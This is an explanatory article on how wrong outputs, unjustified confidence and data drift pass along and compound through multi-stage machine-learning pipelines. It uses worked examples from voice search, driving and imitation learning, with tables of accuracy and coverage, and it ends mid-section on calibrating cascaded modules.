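# How errors, overconfidence and drift accumulate in multi-stage machine-learning pipelines

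## Pipelines of learned models and the terms needed to describe them

A machine-learning pipeline is a series of models, often mixed with hand-written steps, in which each model after the first uses the output of an earlier one. Voice assistants turn speech into text and then text into an action. Driving software estimates distances from camera images and then uses them to detect pedestrians. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers who maintain commercial models, and note that predictions are often intermediate steps. Mistakes, unjustified confidence and changes in the data can therefore pass from one model to the next, and can grow or shrink along the way.

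Each step of a pipeline, learned or hand-written, is a *stage*. The *interface* is what one stage passes to the next: a single label, a list of candidates, or a full probability distribution. Earlier stages are *upstream* of a given stage, and later stages are *downstream* of it.

### One misheard word

*Speech-to-Retrieval (S2R)*, a Google Research report by Variani and Riley (2025), gives an example from voice search. Someone asks aloud for "the Scream painting", meaning the one by Edvard Munch. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, and a search engine fetches pages that match the text. If a language model then writes a short answer from those pages, the pipeline has three stages.

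The recogniser puts an "n" where the "m" should be. The search engine receives "screen painting" and returns pages about techniques for painting screens, and the language model writes a fluent paragraph on how to paint a screen. Only the recogniser makes a mistake. The pages match the query and the answer summarises them faithfully, so both later stages would pass a test of their own work.

Variani and Riley identify two problems here, information loss and error propagation. Information is lost because the recogniser reduces the recording to one string of text and drops cues in the sound that might have identified the right word. The error propagates because the search engine typically cannot correct the string. The string is a *point estimate*, a single best guess with no measure of its uncertainty. If the recogniser had instead passed on "screen painting" at 55% and "Scream painting" at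 40% (invented figures), the search engine could have considered the second reading in light of the painting's fame. *Recovery* is when a later stage produces a correct output from an incorrect input.

To measure how much transcription errors hurt search, Variani and Riley ran the same search system on recogniser and human transcripts of the same spoken queries. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of the first correct result. The human transcripts gave clearly better results in every language tested, but languages with fewer wrong words did not reliably have better search results. A count of wrong words is a poor guide to the harm downstream because one wrong consonant in "Scream" ruins the search, while losing "the" from the query has no effect on it.

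### Chains and graphs

The example so far is a straight chain, but many systems branch. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, describe a machine-learning system as a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they began. Each point is a model, and each arrow carries one model's output into another model's input. If *x* is the example that enters the system, the output of a model *w* is

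f_w(x) = w( x^(w), f_v(x) for every model v with an arrow into w )

where x^(w) is the part of the original example that *w* reads directly. The smallest branching case has two models that both feed a third.

The voice search pipeline also branches. The answer writer takes both the question and the pages as input, so the transcript reaches it by two routes. Two routes can be a safeguard when the sources are independent, but here both come from the same transcript. If the transcript contains a wrong word, the question and the pages agree because they share that error, and a check that the pages match the question would not detect it.

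Recent systems built around language models have an even less fixed structure. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such "compound AI systems", describes each one as a graph in which every point is a call to a language model, a retrieval step or an outside tool, and every arrow has a condition. The query and the intermediate outputs determine which arrows are active, so the route varies between queries. Some systems also contain loops, such as models that debate over several turns. An early mistake in such a system can change which stages run, as well as what they receive.

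### Why build in stages

A single model that went straight from sound to result would avoid transcription errors because it would produce no transcript. Google has built such a model for the first two stages. It places recordings and documents in the same mathematical space, so the search can start from the sound. Variani and Riley report that it performed better than the older chain and came close to the results obtained with human transcripts, and that it now serves users in several languages.

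Many builders cannot train their models jointly, for reasons that Wu and colleagues list. Different teams own different models, and some models come from a cloud provider whose customers cannot alter them. The training data may sit in separate data centres. A personalisation model may need retraining every few hours, which is impractical for a large language model. Hundreds or thousands of models can depend on one upstream model, and it is hard to decide how much weight each should get in joint training. The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed work under similar arrangements, with dedicated data teams in the larger firms and models that retrain on a schedule.

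Some parts of a pipeline cannot be trained together by backpropagation, the usual method for neural networks. Backpropagation traces the final error back through every layer and adjusts each one, which works only where a small change in a layer's settings produces a smooth change in the result. Decision trees and calls to outside programs do not meet this condition. Lee and colleagues describe substitutes, including written criticism from another language model.

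A pipeline is also easier to inspect than a single network. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) points out that engineers have long tested complex machines and software by splitting them into units with a known role, because the failures of a small unit are easier to understand and guard against. A neural network has no such units inside it, but in a pipeline engineers can at least inspect what one network passes to the next. For example, they can open the transcript and read "screen".

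However, the parts of a pipeline are less separate than the diagram suggests. As Wu and colleagues observe, learned models lack the explicit specification that lets a programmer improve a conventional software module without disturbing the rest, and they become entangled with their neighbours. *Optimas* (2025), a method for tuning compound systems, starts from the same problem: components that are each well optimised may still work poorly together, because an upstream component may be trained without any information about which outputs help the next one.

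### Calibration

A stage can pass on a confidence figure along with its output, but the figure is useful only if it reflects how likely the output is to be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition of *calibration*. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*, a fraction *p* of the predictions made with that confidence are correct. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, for example, 80 should be correct. Any gap between confidence and accuracy is *miscalibration*, and it is called *overconfidence* when the confidence is too high.

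*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of solving, estimate its probability of solving each one, and then attempt them. They removed problems that already had solutions or had flawed wording, which left 87.

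| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The stated chances imply about 54 solutions to these open problems, but the model found nine. The usual summary of such a table is the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between stated and observed frequency, with each row weighted by its share of the cases. Here it is 0.513, or about 51 percentage points.

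Calibration and informativeness are separate properties. If the model had assigned 10.3% to every problem, it would have been perfectly calibrated on average but no help in choosing among them. Its actual estimates were far too high, yet a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. A downstream stage that only needs candidates ranked can therefore use miscalibrated scores, but a stage that acts on scores above a fixed threshold, or multiplies them into a larger estimate, needs them to be calibrated.

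The gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller on everyday tasks. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 language models and found that their stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were correct. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, so subtracting nine points from every stated confidence would not correct the errors. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true chance of being correct was 9.6%.

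Accurate models are not always well calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that a small, older image network had confidence close to its accuracy, while a much deeper and more accurate one was clearly overconfident. The evidence from newer systems is more mixed. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models 200 four-choice questions and scored each model by the average squared gap between its stated probability and the outcome. Five models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The study also reports that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the evidence for this is weak because that model and the one reported as best calibrated tied at 0.103, and the score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

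### Noise and missing knowledge

A prediction can have a confidence of 50% because the data are random or noisy (*aleatoric* uncertainty) or because the predictor's knowledge is limited (*epistemic* uncertainty). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example of each. Nobody can do better than 50% when predicting the toss of a fair coin. Someone who doesn't know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail may also say 50%, but can remove the uncertainty by looking the word up in a dictionary.

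In the voice-search example, noise from a passing lorry may mask the last consonant, so that the recording fits "m" and "n" equally well. More training recordings will not resolve this ambiguity. They will help if the recogniser fails because its training data included few speakers with a Norwegian accent, provided the new recordings are of such speakers.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than these examples suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that it depends on the information available to the model: two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when a second is added. This matters at every interface. A search engine that receives only the words "screen painting" can only guess which painting this user wants, however many more text queries it sees. The recording, or the recogniser's second guess, would remove much of the doubt. Kirchhof,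 Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) make a similar point in *Position*: a chatbot can reduce an apparently irreducible ambiguity by asking the user a question. They also cite experiments in which numerical estimates of the two uncertainties had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so software that reports them separately may be measuring nearly the same thing twice.

More data does not always supply missing knowledge. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction. All the training examples come from region A, where labels are coin flips, while a hidden switch determines the label in region B. No number of examples from A gives any information about the switch, but a single example from B reveals it. Similarly, if an answer writer is trained only on pages fetched with correct transcripts, more such pages may not show how it behaves when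 the transcript is wrong.

### Distribution shift

Confidence figures and error rates describe a model on a particular stream of data. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a stage was trained on and the data it now receives, and *drift* is shift that develops over time. The standard classification of shifts starts from the joint distribution of inputs X and answers Y, which factors as P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students have learned, distinguishes the cases by which factor changes.

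In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and answers does not. When children start using voice search, for example, the recordings sound different, but the same sounds still stand for the same words. In *concept drift*, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change, as when users keep asking who the prime minister is after an election. In *label shift*, how common each answer is changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a disease that becomes more widespread while its symptoms in an infected person stay the same.

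These categories do not always apply. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that a change in the relation between inputs and answers is ill-defined where old and new inputs do not overlap. For example, if new users speak a language absent from the training data, there is no old relation to compare with the new one.

In a pipeline, the same change can also be a different kind of shift for each stage. Suppose the recogniser begins to write "screen" for "scream" more often because its users have changed. For the recogniser, this is covariate shift. For the search engine, the relation between input and correct answer has changed, because people whose query arrives as "screen painting" now more often want pages about Munch. A downstream model's input can also shift when the world has not changed. Wu and colleagues note that updating an upstream model can alter what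 a downstream model receives even when the test set is fixed.

### Wrong outputs, unjustified confidence and changed data

Errors, overconfidence and drift can all accumulate along a pipeline, but in different ways. An error is a wrong output for a single query, and someone can check it against the truth. A later stage can recover from it or add another error.

Overconfidence can be detected only across many queries, because one wrong answer given at 95% confidence doesn't show that the figure was too high. It can grow while the number of mistakes stays the same. If the recogniser's 55% confidence is lost at the interface between stages and the answer writer attaches 95% to its paragraph, the paragraph is no more wrong than before, but the user no longer sees the warning. Recalibration can correct the confidence figures without changing any answers.

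Data can change without any component making a mistake. If a recogniser is improved and begins to capitalise titles, its transcripts get better, but they may be unfamiliar input for a search engine trained on lower-case text, which could then return worse results.

Drift can also undo calibration. The recalibration methods that Guo and colleagues tested assume that the data used for recalibration and the data seen later come from the same distribution. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the problem with their coin example. A long run of tosses supports a narrow estimate of the coin's bias, but if someone may swap the coin between tosses, we can no longer use those results to judge how uncertain the next toss is.

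## How errors multiply, grow or die out along a chain

Suppose every stage of a pipeline gives the right output with probability *p* when its input is right, and no stage repairs a wrong input. After *n* stages the output is right with probability p^n. At p = 0.95 that is 0.77 after five stages and 0.60 after ten, so a ten-stage pipeline fails on about two queries in five. If the stages differ in accuracy, the probability of a right output is the product of their accuracies.

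This *product rule* is the usual first estimate for a chain. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical treatment of how unreliable problem-solvers combine, explains that the rule assumes errors at different stages are independent and the result is right only if every stage is right. The second assumption excludes recovery from errors.

*CornViT* (2026), which sorts images of corn kernels, is a typical example of the rule in use. Its three models decide whether a kernel is pure, whether it is flat and whether its embryo faces up, with accuracies of 93.8%, 94.1% and 91.1%. Multiplying these gives about 80% for getting all three right. The three models were not run together on one test set, and the paper notes that the true figure depends on how their errors correlate.

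There is a version of the rule that does not need independence. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) multiplies the probability that each stage succeeds *given that everything before it went right*. For two stages this is just

P(both right) = P(first right) × P(second right, given that the first is right)

These conditional accuracies can differ from the accuracies developers measure by testing each stage separately. In the corn example, the orientation model was right on 91.1% of 293 test images. In a working pipeline, it would receive only kernels the purity model had accepted. If the purity model tends to reject blurred images, the orientation model will receive sharper images than those in its test set, and the product of the separate accuracies will underestimate the pipeline's accuracy.

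### When errors fall on the same cases

Without independence, the accuracies of the separate stages only fix a range. Aksu derives both ends of it for chains without recovery. The chain cannot be right more often than its weakest stage. It also cannot fail more often than the sum of the stages' error rates, which is how often it fails when no two stages ever go wrong on the same query. For stages that are each 95% accurate, the range is wide:

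| Stages | Errors never coincide | Independent errors | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

The product is much closer to the bottom of the range than to the top, at least for short chains. A five-stage pipeline does about two points worse than the product rule predicts when its stages fail on different inputs, and up to 18 points better when they fail on the same ones.

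Errors can cluster simply because some inputs are hard for every stage. Suppose 90% of voice queries concern well-known subjects, which every stage handles correctly, and 10% concern obscure ones, on which each stage is right half the time. Each stage is still 95% accurate on average. A pipeline of five such stages answers 90% of queries correctly, compared with 77% if errors were independent, because most errors fall on queries that an earlier stage has already got wrong. Only about 3% of the obscure queries get a right answer, which the overall average doesn't show.

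The opposite case arises when each stage has its own weakness. If five stages each fail on a different 5% of queries, a quarter of all queries fail. For the corn kernels, the range runs from 79% to 91%, provided that all three accuracies hold for the same population of kernels. *CornViT* describes its 80% as a rough lower bound, but the guaranteed lower bound is slightly below that. (Clustering helps a chain in which every stage must be right, but it weakens voting among several models, which works best when they fail on different cases.)

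The product rule implies that a pipeline should have as few stages as possible only if *p* stays the same however the builder divides the work. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, gave language models a tax task made up of five decisions and varied how many workers shared it. Over 40 synthetic cases with five runs each, a single worker got 72% right, five workers got 77%, and two arrangements in between both got 83%, so accuracy did not fall steadily with each extra hand-off. The single worker tended to fail first at deciding which country's tax applied, and the five workers at the last decision, which depends on all the others. The lead of the in-between arrangements over five workers fell short of the margin Santos had set in advance, so the best number of workers for this task is still uncertain.

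### Recovery

Suppose now that a stage turns a wrong input into a right output with probability *r*. For example, a search engine might return pages about Munch for "screen painting" because it has a record of what people who typed those words went on to click. Let a_k be the probability that the output of stage *k* is right. Either the previous output was right and the stage preserved it, or the previous output was wrong and the stage repaired it:

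a_k = p · a_(k−1) + r · (1 − a_(k−1))

Accuracy stops changing when the share of cases that a stage breaks equals the share that it repairs. Setting a_k equal to a_(k−1) gives the level at which this happens:

a = r / (1 − p + r)

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.3, accuracy levels off at 0.30/0.35, or about 0.86. The gap between accuracy and this level is multiplied by p − r = 0.65 at each stage, so it almost disappears after ten stages. In the table, p stays at 0.95 and the first input is correct.

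| Chance of repair, r | After 5 stages | After 10 | After 50 | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A chain's accuracy can be stable even when its output is useless. Take a chain that passes along a yes-or-no answer, where each stage copies the answer faithfully 95% of the time and flips it otherwise. A wrong answer becomes right again only when a second mistake flips it back, so r = 0.05. The chain's accuracy settles at 50%, no better than tossing a coin. To correct errors more reliably than by chance, a later stage needs evidence about the truth besides the wrong answer it received, such as the original recording or knowledge of what users usually want. Fault-injection experiments on language-model pipelines, including *Re-derivability Decides What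 a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026), link recovery to whether a later stage can work out the lost result again.

*ReCAPA* (2026), a method for limiting cascading failures, defines an *error propagation rate* to measure how long a mistake keeps doing harm. The rate is the probability of an error *k* steps after a first mistake, minus the same probability in matched runs without that mistake. A value near zero means the system has contained the mistake, and a negative value means the system became less error-prone after it. In the simple model above, the rate is (p − r)^k. With p = 0.95 and r = 0.3, a mistake raises the chance of a wrong output by 65 percentage points one stage later and by 12 points five stages later.

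In the model, *r* is the same at every stage, but in real pipelines it can vary. If the purity model in *CornViT* wrongly rejects a kernel, the kernel never reaches the other two models, so no later stage can repair the error. A builder can also raise *r* at chosen points. Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, applies a result of John von Neumann's to chains of small language models. Regular checks can keep the error bounded however long the chain is, as long as they remove more error than they introduce.

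### Numerical errors and error gain

Many stages output numbers, such as the distance to a pedestrian. A predicted distance is almost never exactly right, so for these stages we need to know how far off the output is. The *error gain* of a stage is the factor by which it enlarges or shrinks an error in its input. If a 2-centimetre error in the input shifts the output by 1 centimetre, the gain is 0.5.

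Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, derive a bound on the error of a whole chain. They compare a pipeline of learned stages with an ideal pipeline of exact ones that starts from the same input. Let e_k be the distance between the two outputs after stage *k*. Part of this distance comes from the learned stage itself, which is off by at most ε_k even when its input is perfect. The rest comes from the discrepancy that the stage inherits, which it multiplies by at most L_k, the largest error gain that the exact stage has anywhere (its *Lipschitz constant*). Hence

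e_k ≤ ε_k + L_k · e_(k−1), with e_0 = 0

Substituting each line into the next shows what happens to each stage's error:

e_1 ≤ ε_1

e_2 ≤ ε_2 + L_2 · ε_1

e_3 ≤ ε_3 + L_3 · ε_2 + L_3 · L_2 · ε_1

In general, the final error is at most the sum of the stages' own errors, each multiplied by the gains of all the stages after it. The result depends heavily on whether the gains are above or below 1. Here are three chains of ten stages, each with an error of 0.01 per stage:

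| Gain L at every stage | Bound after 10 stages | Part due to the first stage | With more stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1% | stays at 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 10% | rises by 0.01 per stage |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 34% | rises about 1.5-fold per stage |

The first stage matters most in a chain that amplifies errors and hardly at all in one that shrinks them. A product is the same in any order, so the product rule does not support the conclusion Ferreira draws from it, that the quality of early stages dominates the result. That conclusion does hold for numerical chains with gains above 1.

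A stage that computes exactly can still turn small errors in its input into large errors in its output. Software that computes a car's speed from two positions measured a tenth of a second apart only subtracts and divides, so it adds no error of its own. But if each position can be off by 0.1 metres, the speed can be off by 2 metres per second.

Rocha and colleagues point out that a chain of exact stages has no error, whatever the gains. This holds only if the interfaces carry everything the later stages need. *Generative Forecasting from Coarse Observations* (2026) analyses forecasts made in several short steps from partial measurements. Even if every step is the best possible given the current measurements, each one starts without information about the unmeasured part of the system, so the forecast can end up wrong. Learning errors add to this, and later steps can enlarge them. Shorter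 steps can be easier to learn, but taking more of them means discarding information more often. The study's bounds do not determine how many steps are best.

### Why the worst case is usually too pessimistic

The actual error equals the bound only if every stage makes its largest possible error, every later stage applies its largest gain, and all the errors push the output in the same direction. This rarely happens. In a chain of ten stages with a gain of 1, suppose each stage adds an error that is typically 0.01 but equally likely to be positive or negative. If the errors are uncorrelated, many of them cancel, and the typical final error is about 0.03 rather than 0.10.

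That cancellation needs the errors to be uncorrelated, as does the simple product rule. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) gives an exact formula for the average squared error at the end of a chain. The formula has a term for every pair of steps, and the terms for different steps drop out only if the errors average zero and are uncorrelated. According to the study, reusing one trained model at several steps generally makes its errors correlated. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), which concerns the networks behind language models, describes how such correlation can make the variance of the accumulated error on long inputs grow with the square of the length instead of in proportion to it. Over ten steps, the typical error would then be ten times the error of one step instead of about three times.

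When a stage passes on several numbers at once, how much an error grows also depends on its direction. A stage may triple an error in one number and almost erase an error in another, so the worst-case gain is a poor predictor of how errors in other directions will change.

Measured gains give much better error estimates than worst-case gains. *Universal Local Error and Realized Amplification for the First-Order EDM Predictor* (2026) tested this on a diffusion model, which generates data by starting from noise and removing it in steps. The test used between 17 and 1,088 steps on a simple one-dimensional distribution, for which the correct result can be computed precisely. Doubling the number of steps reduced the sum of the errors made at each step by nearly half, but reduced the final error by only about a third. The measured amplification accounted for this difference at the largest step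 counts. A bound built from the measured errors was 35–40% too high, close enough to be useful for planning.

Small numerical errors can also disappear when a stage turns numbers into a label. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* shows that the label cannot change if the accumulated error is smaller than half the gap between the two highest scores, divided by the gain of the scoring step. If the scores are 0.60 for "scream" and 0.40 for "screen", and the scoring step has a gain of 1, any accumulated error below 0.10 leaves the word unchanged. The ten-stage chain with gains of 0.5 would therefore keep the same word, because its error cannot exceed 0.02. If the scores were 0.505 and 0.495, an error of 0.01 could replace one word with the other, and the next stage would receive a different query.

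### Error gain in linked predictors

Horstmann, Wagner and Fröhlich (2023), in *A Method to Evaluate the Performance of Predictors in Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured how errors pass between neural networks that can stand in for broken sensors. Their data came from a hydraulic test rig with 17 monitored variables, including pressures, temperatures and motor power. For each variable, they trained a small network on fault-free data to predict its next value from three closely correlated variables. They trained a second set of networks that could use the variable's own last value.

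Half a second into each run, they then replaced some sensor readings with predictions and tracked the error. They compared this error with an estimate from a recursion much like the one above, in which each network's gain is its slope at the current predicted inputs. To forecast whether the error in a loop would stay within limits, they used each network's largest slope instead. When two networks feed each other, an error passes through both before it returns, so the gain per step is the square root of the product of the two gains.

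| Arrangement | Gain per step | What happened to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted motor power feeds a pressure predictor | no loop | stayed roughly the same |
| Two pressure predictors feed each other | 0.68 | rose, then stayed within limits |
| A pressure and a motor-power predictor feed each other | 1.02 | kept growing |
| A pressure predictor feeds itself | 0.36 | rose, then stayed within limits |
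| Another pressure predictor feeds itself | 1.01 | kept growing |

In every loop, the gain correctly predicted whether the error would keep growing. The recursion also explains why errors still build up in a stable loop. With a gain of 0.68, they can reach about three times the error a network makes on real readings. The estimate was intended as an upper bound, and in the plain chain it was higher than the actual error.

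The evidence covers only five arrangements on one machine. A gain above 1 suggests that errors will grow but doesn't prove it, because the largest slope may apply only to a small part of the network's input range. Errors also can't grow forever, although Horstmann and colleagues describe the growth as unbounded. Their networks use units whose outputs level off for extreme inputs, so the predictions and their errors must eventually stop growing. The predictions may be useless by then, since an error doubles about every 35 steps at a gain of 1.02.

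### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

All the calculations so far assume that each stage has a fixed error rate or a fixed maximum error. This assumption can fail badly when a model's outputs determine its next inputs. *Imitation learning* trains a model to copy an expert, for example by learning to steer from recordings of a human driver. The recordings mostly show a car in the middle of its lane. Once the model has steered a little too far to one side, it receives a view of the road that was rare or absent in its training data, and it is more likely to make another mistake.

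*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) considers a model that disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations the *expert* encounters, where the loss at each step is at most 1. If the error rate stayed at ε, a run of *T* steps would contain about εT mistakes. The paper shows that the extra loss can instead be of the order of εT².

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for why errors can grow with the square of the number of steps, *T*. The model makes its first mistake at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it gets every later step wrong too, it makes *T* − *t* + 1 mistakes in total. Weighting these totals by their probabilities and summing over *t* gives an expected number of mistakes of at most about εT², or *T* if that is smaller, since there are only *T* steps.

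With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, about 90% of runs contain no mistake. In the others, the model goes wrong about halfway through on average and never recovers, so the average over all runs is 4.9 wrong steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average would be 0.1. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises the average to 18.8, almost four times as high.

This can happen even when the model is able to recover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. Its error rate is ε when the previous item is correct, but in use its input is its own previous prediction. Its expected number of mistakes follows the same formula that the recovery recursion gives for the yes-or-no chain, where only a second mistake can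 cancel the first. With ε = 0.01, the model makes about 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps and 29 in 100.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no training method can avoid the quadratic growth in general, even if the learner can interact with the expert during training. Better guarantees therefore need a further assumption about the task. Ross and colleagues give a bound that depends on *u*, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the *model* encounters. Their training method, DAgger, keeps ε low by collecting expert corrections in those situations. If the expert could steer the car back to the middle of the lane within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. If the mistake puts the car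 in a ditch, *u* can be as large as the number of steps left, and the bound is quadratic again.

These results suit tasks with a limited set of actions, where a model can match the expert exactly most of the time. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, note that the right training loss can sometimes remove the effect of length altogether for such tasks. But they prove that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or forces, the error of a model that responds smoothly and without randomness can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a stable physical system, where disturbances die out by themselves.

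The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using its training data. Each has its own expert, whose actions keep that system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but a poor imitation of either expert. Any smooth imitator that copies the demonstrations well must therefore destabilise one of the two. The error gain is below 1 for the system alone and above 1 for the system with the learned controller.

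Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a deliberately difficult system and found that random actions caused larger errors than plain imitation at first. But the errors from random actions did not build up, and over time the plain imitator did worse. Controllers that drew their actions from a diffusion model did better than the plain imitator, and committing to four or eight actions at a time improved them further. The researchers also prove that even plain imitation limits how much errors compound if the expert's recorded runs are spread widely enough.

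## How overconfidence builds up when stages pass on only their best guess

Overconfidence can grow along a pipeline even when every stage estimates its own noise correctly. A point estimate doesn't include its uncertainty, so a stage that receives only a point estimate leaves the upstream uncertainty out of its own uncertainty estimate. By the *law of total variance*, the missing term is the variance in the stage's expected output due to uncertainty about its input.

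### The missing part of the variance

Take a driving pipeline in which a tracker estimates the speed of the car ahead and a forecaster predicts how far that car will travel in the next three seconds. Let Y be the true speed and Z the true distance. Given what the sensors recorded,

Var(Z) = E[ Var(Z | Y) ] + Var( E[Z | Y] )

The first term is the average variance that would remain if the forecaster knew the speed exactly, because the driver may still brake or accelerate. The second term is the variance caused by not knowing the speed. It measures how much the forecast would vary across the speeds that fit the sensor data.

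Suppose the driver's behaviour alone gives a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the speed estimate has a standard deviation of 1 metre per second (both figures are invented). Over three seconds, an error of 1 metre per second shifts the distance by 3 metres. The two variance terms are then 4 and 9, and the total standard deviation is √13, or about 3.6 metres. If the tracker passes on only "15 metres per second", the forecaster treats the speed as having no variance, so the second term disappears. The forecaster's 95% interval is ±3.9 metres when it should be ±7.1 metres, and it contains the true distance only about 72% of the time.

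In a real system, the uncertainty a stage inherits can be similar in size to its intrinsic uncertainty. Péron, Calafiura and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN*, studied a pipeline that reconstructs the paths of particles from the marks they leave in a detector. One network, the Filter, discards unlikely links between marks, and a second network scores the remaining links. The researchers ran each network 100 times with random parts switched off and recorded how much the scores varied. The second network's intrinsic uncertainty, measured by varying that network alone, was roughly equal to the uncertainty it inherited, measured by varying the Filter alone.

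(The paper's equation for the law is correct, but the text below it swaps the names of the terms. It calls the variance of the conditional mean "intrinsic" and the average conditional variance "propagated". The experiments use both names in the right sense.)

### What happens to a 95% interval

The *coverage* of an interval is the share of cases in which it contains the true value. Consider a chain in which every stage adds independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, and the last stage reports only its own noise. It gives a 95% interval of ±1.96 around its output. After *n* stages the actual variance is *n*, so the coverage is

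2Φ(1.96/√n) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This gives 83% after two stages, 67% after four and 49% after nine.

Every stage in this chain has an error gain of 1. Other gains change the result considerably:

| Stages | Coverage with gain 0.5 | Gain 1 | Gain 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% | 72% |
| 4 | 91% | 67% | 34% |
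| 9 | 91% | 49% | 5% |

Ignoring upstream noise lowers coverage by only a few points when the gain is 0.5, but when the gain is 1.5 the interval soon becomes almost worthless. Testing the last stage on correct inputs would show 95% coverage in all of these chains.

The figures also depend on the noise being independent across stages. If all the stages made the same error, coverage after four stages at a gain of 1 would be 38% instead of 67%.

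### Training on real upstream outputs

Passing on only a point estimate does not always make the next stage overconfident. If developers train the downstream stage on real upstream outputs paired with true final answers, its training errors include those inherited from upstream. In the two-stage chain with a gain of 1, the total error has a variance of 2, and the downstream stage can learn to give an interval of ±2.77. That interval has 95% coverage even though the upstream stage passes on no uncertainty estimate.

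However, this calibration holds only on average. Suppose half the inputs are clear and carry no upstream noise, while the other half are poor and carry noise with a variance of 2. Nothing in the stage's input distinguishes the two groups, so it gives every case the same interval. An interval that covers 95% of all cases covers more than 99% of the clear ones and about 90% of the poor ones.

The learned interval's coverage also depends on the upstream stage staying the same. If the upstream variance rises from 1 to 4, the interval of ±2.77 covers only 78% of cases. If an improved upstream model cuts the variance to 0.25, coverage rises to 99% and the interval is wider than it needs to be.

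Medical statisticians have studied the same problem in models that predict a patient's risk. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) compared exact measurements, such as weight read from a scale, with less precise ones, such as weight reported by the patient. Random measurement error makes a model worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, but a logistic regression fitted to imprecise values does not systematically over- or underestimate risk in the data it was fitted to. In the paper's simulations, miscalibration appeared when the method of measurement differed between development and use. If a model is fitted to scale readings and then used with self-reported weights, its coefficient for weight is too large and its risk estimates are too extreme. A model fitted to self-reported weights and then used with scale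 readings gives estimates that are too moderate.

The effect can be estimated before a model goes into use. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) propose a method for this in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* and apply it to a model of diabetes risk that uses body mass index.

### Why calibrated stages do not make a calibrated pipeline

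Teams that build their stages separately often calibrate them separately too, giving each stage correct inputs. *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this practice on a two-stage system. The first network estimated depth from photographs of building interiors in the Matterport3D dataset. The second used pairs of depth maps to predict how much two views overlap. The researchers trained and calibrated the second network on true depth maps, then ran it on estimated ones.

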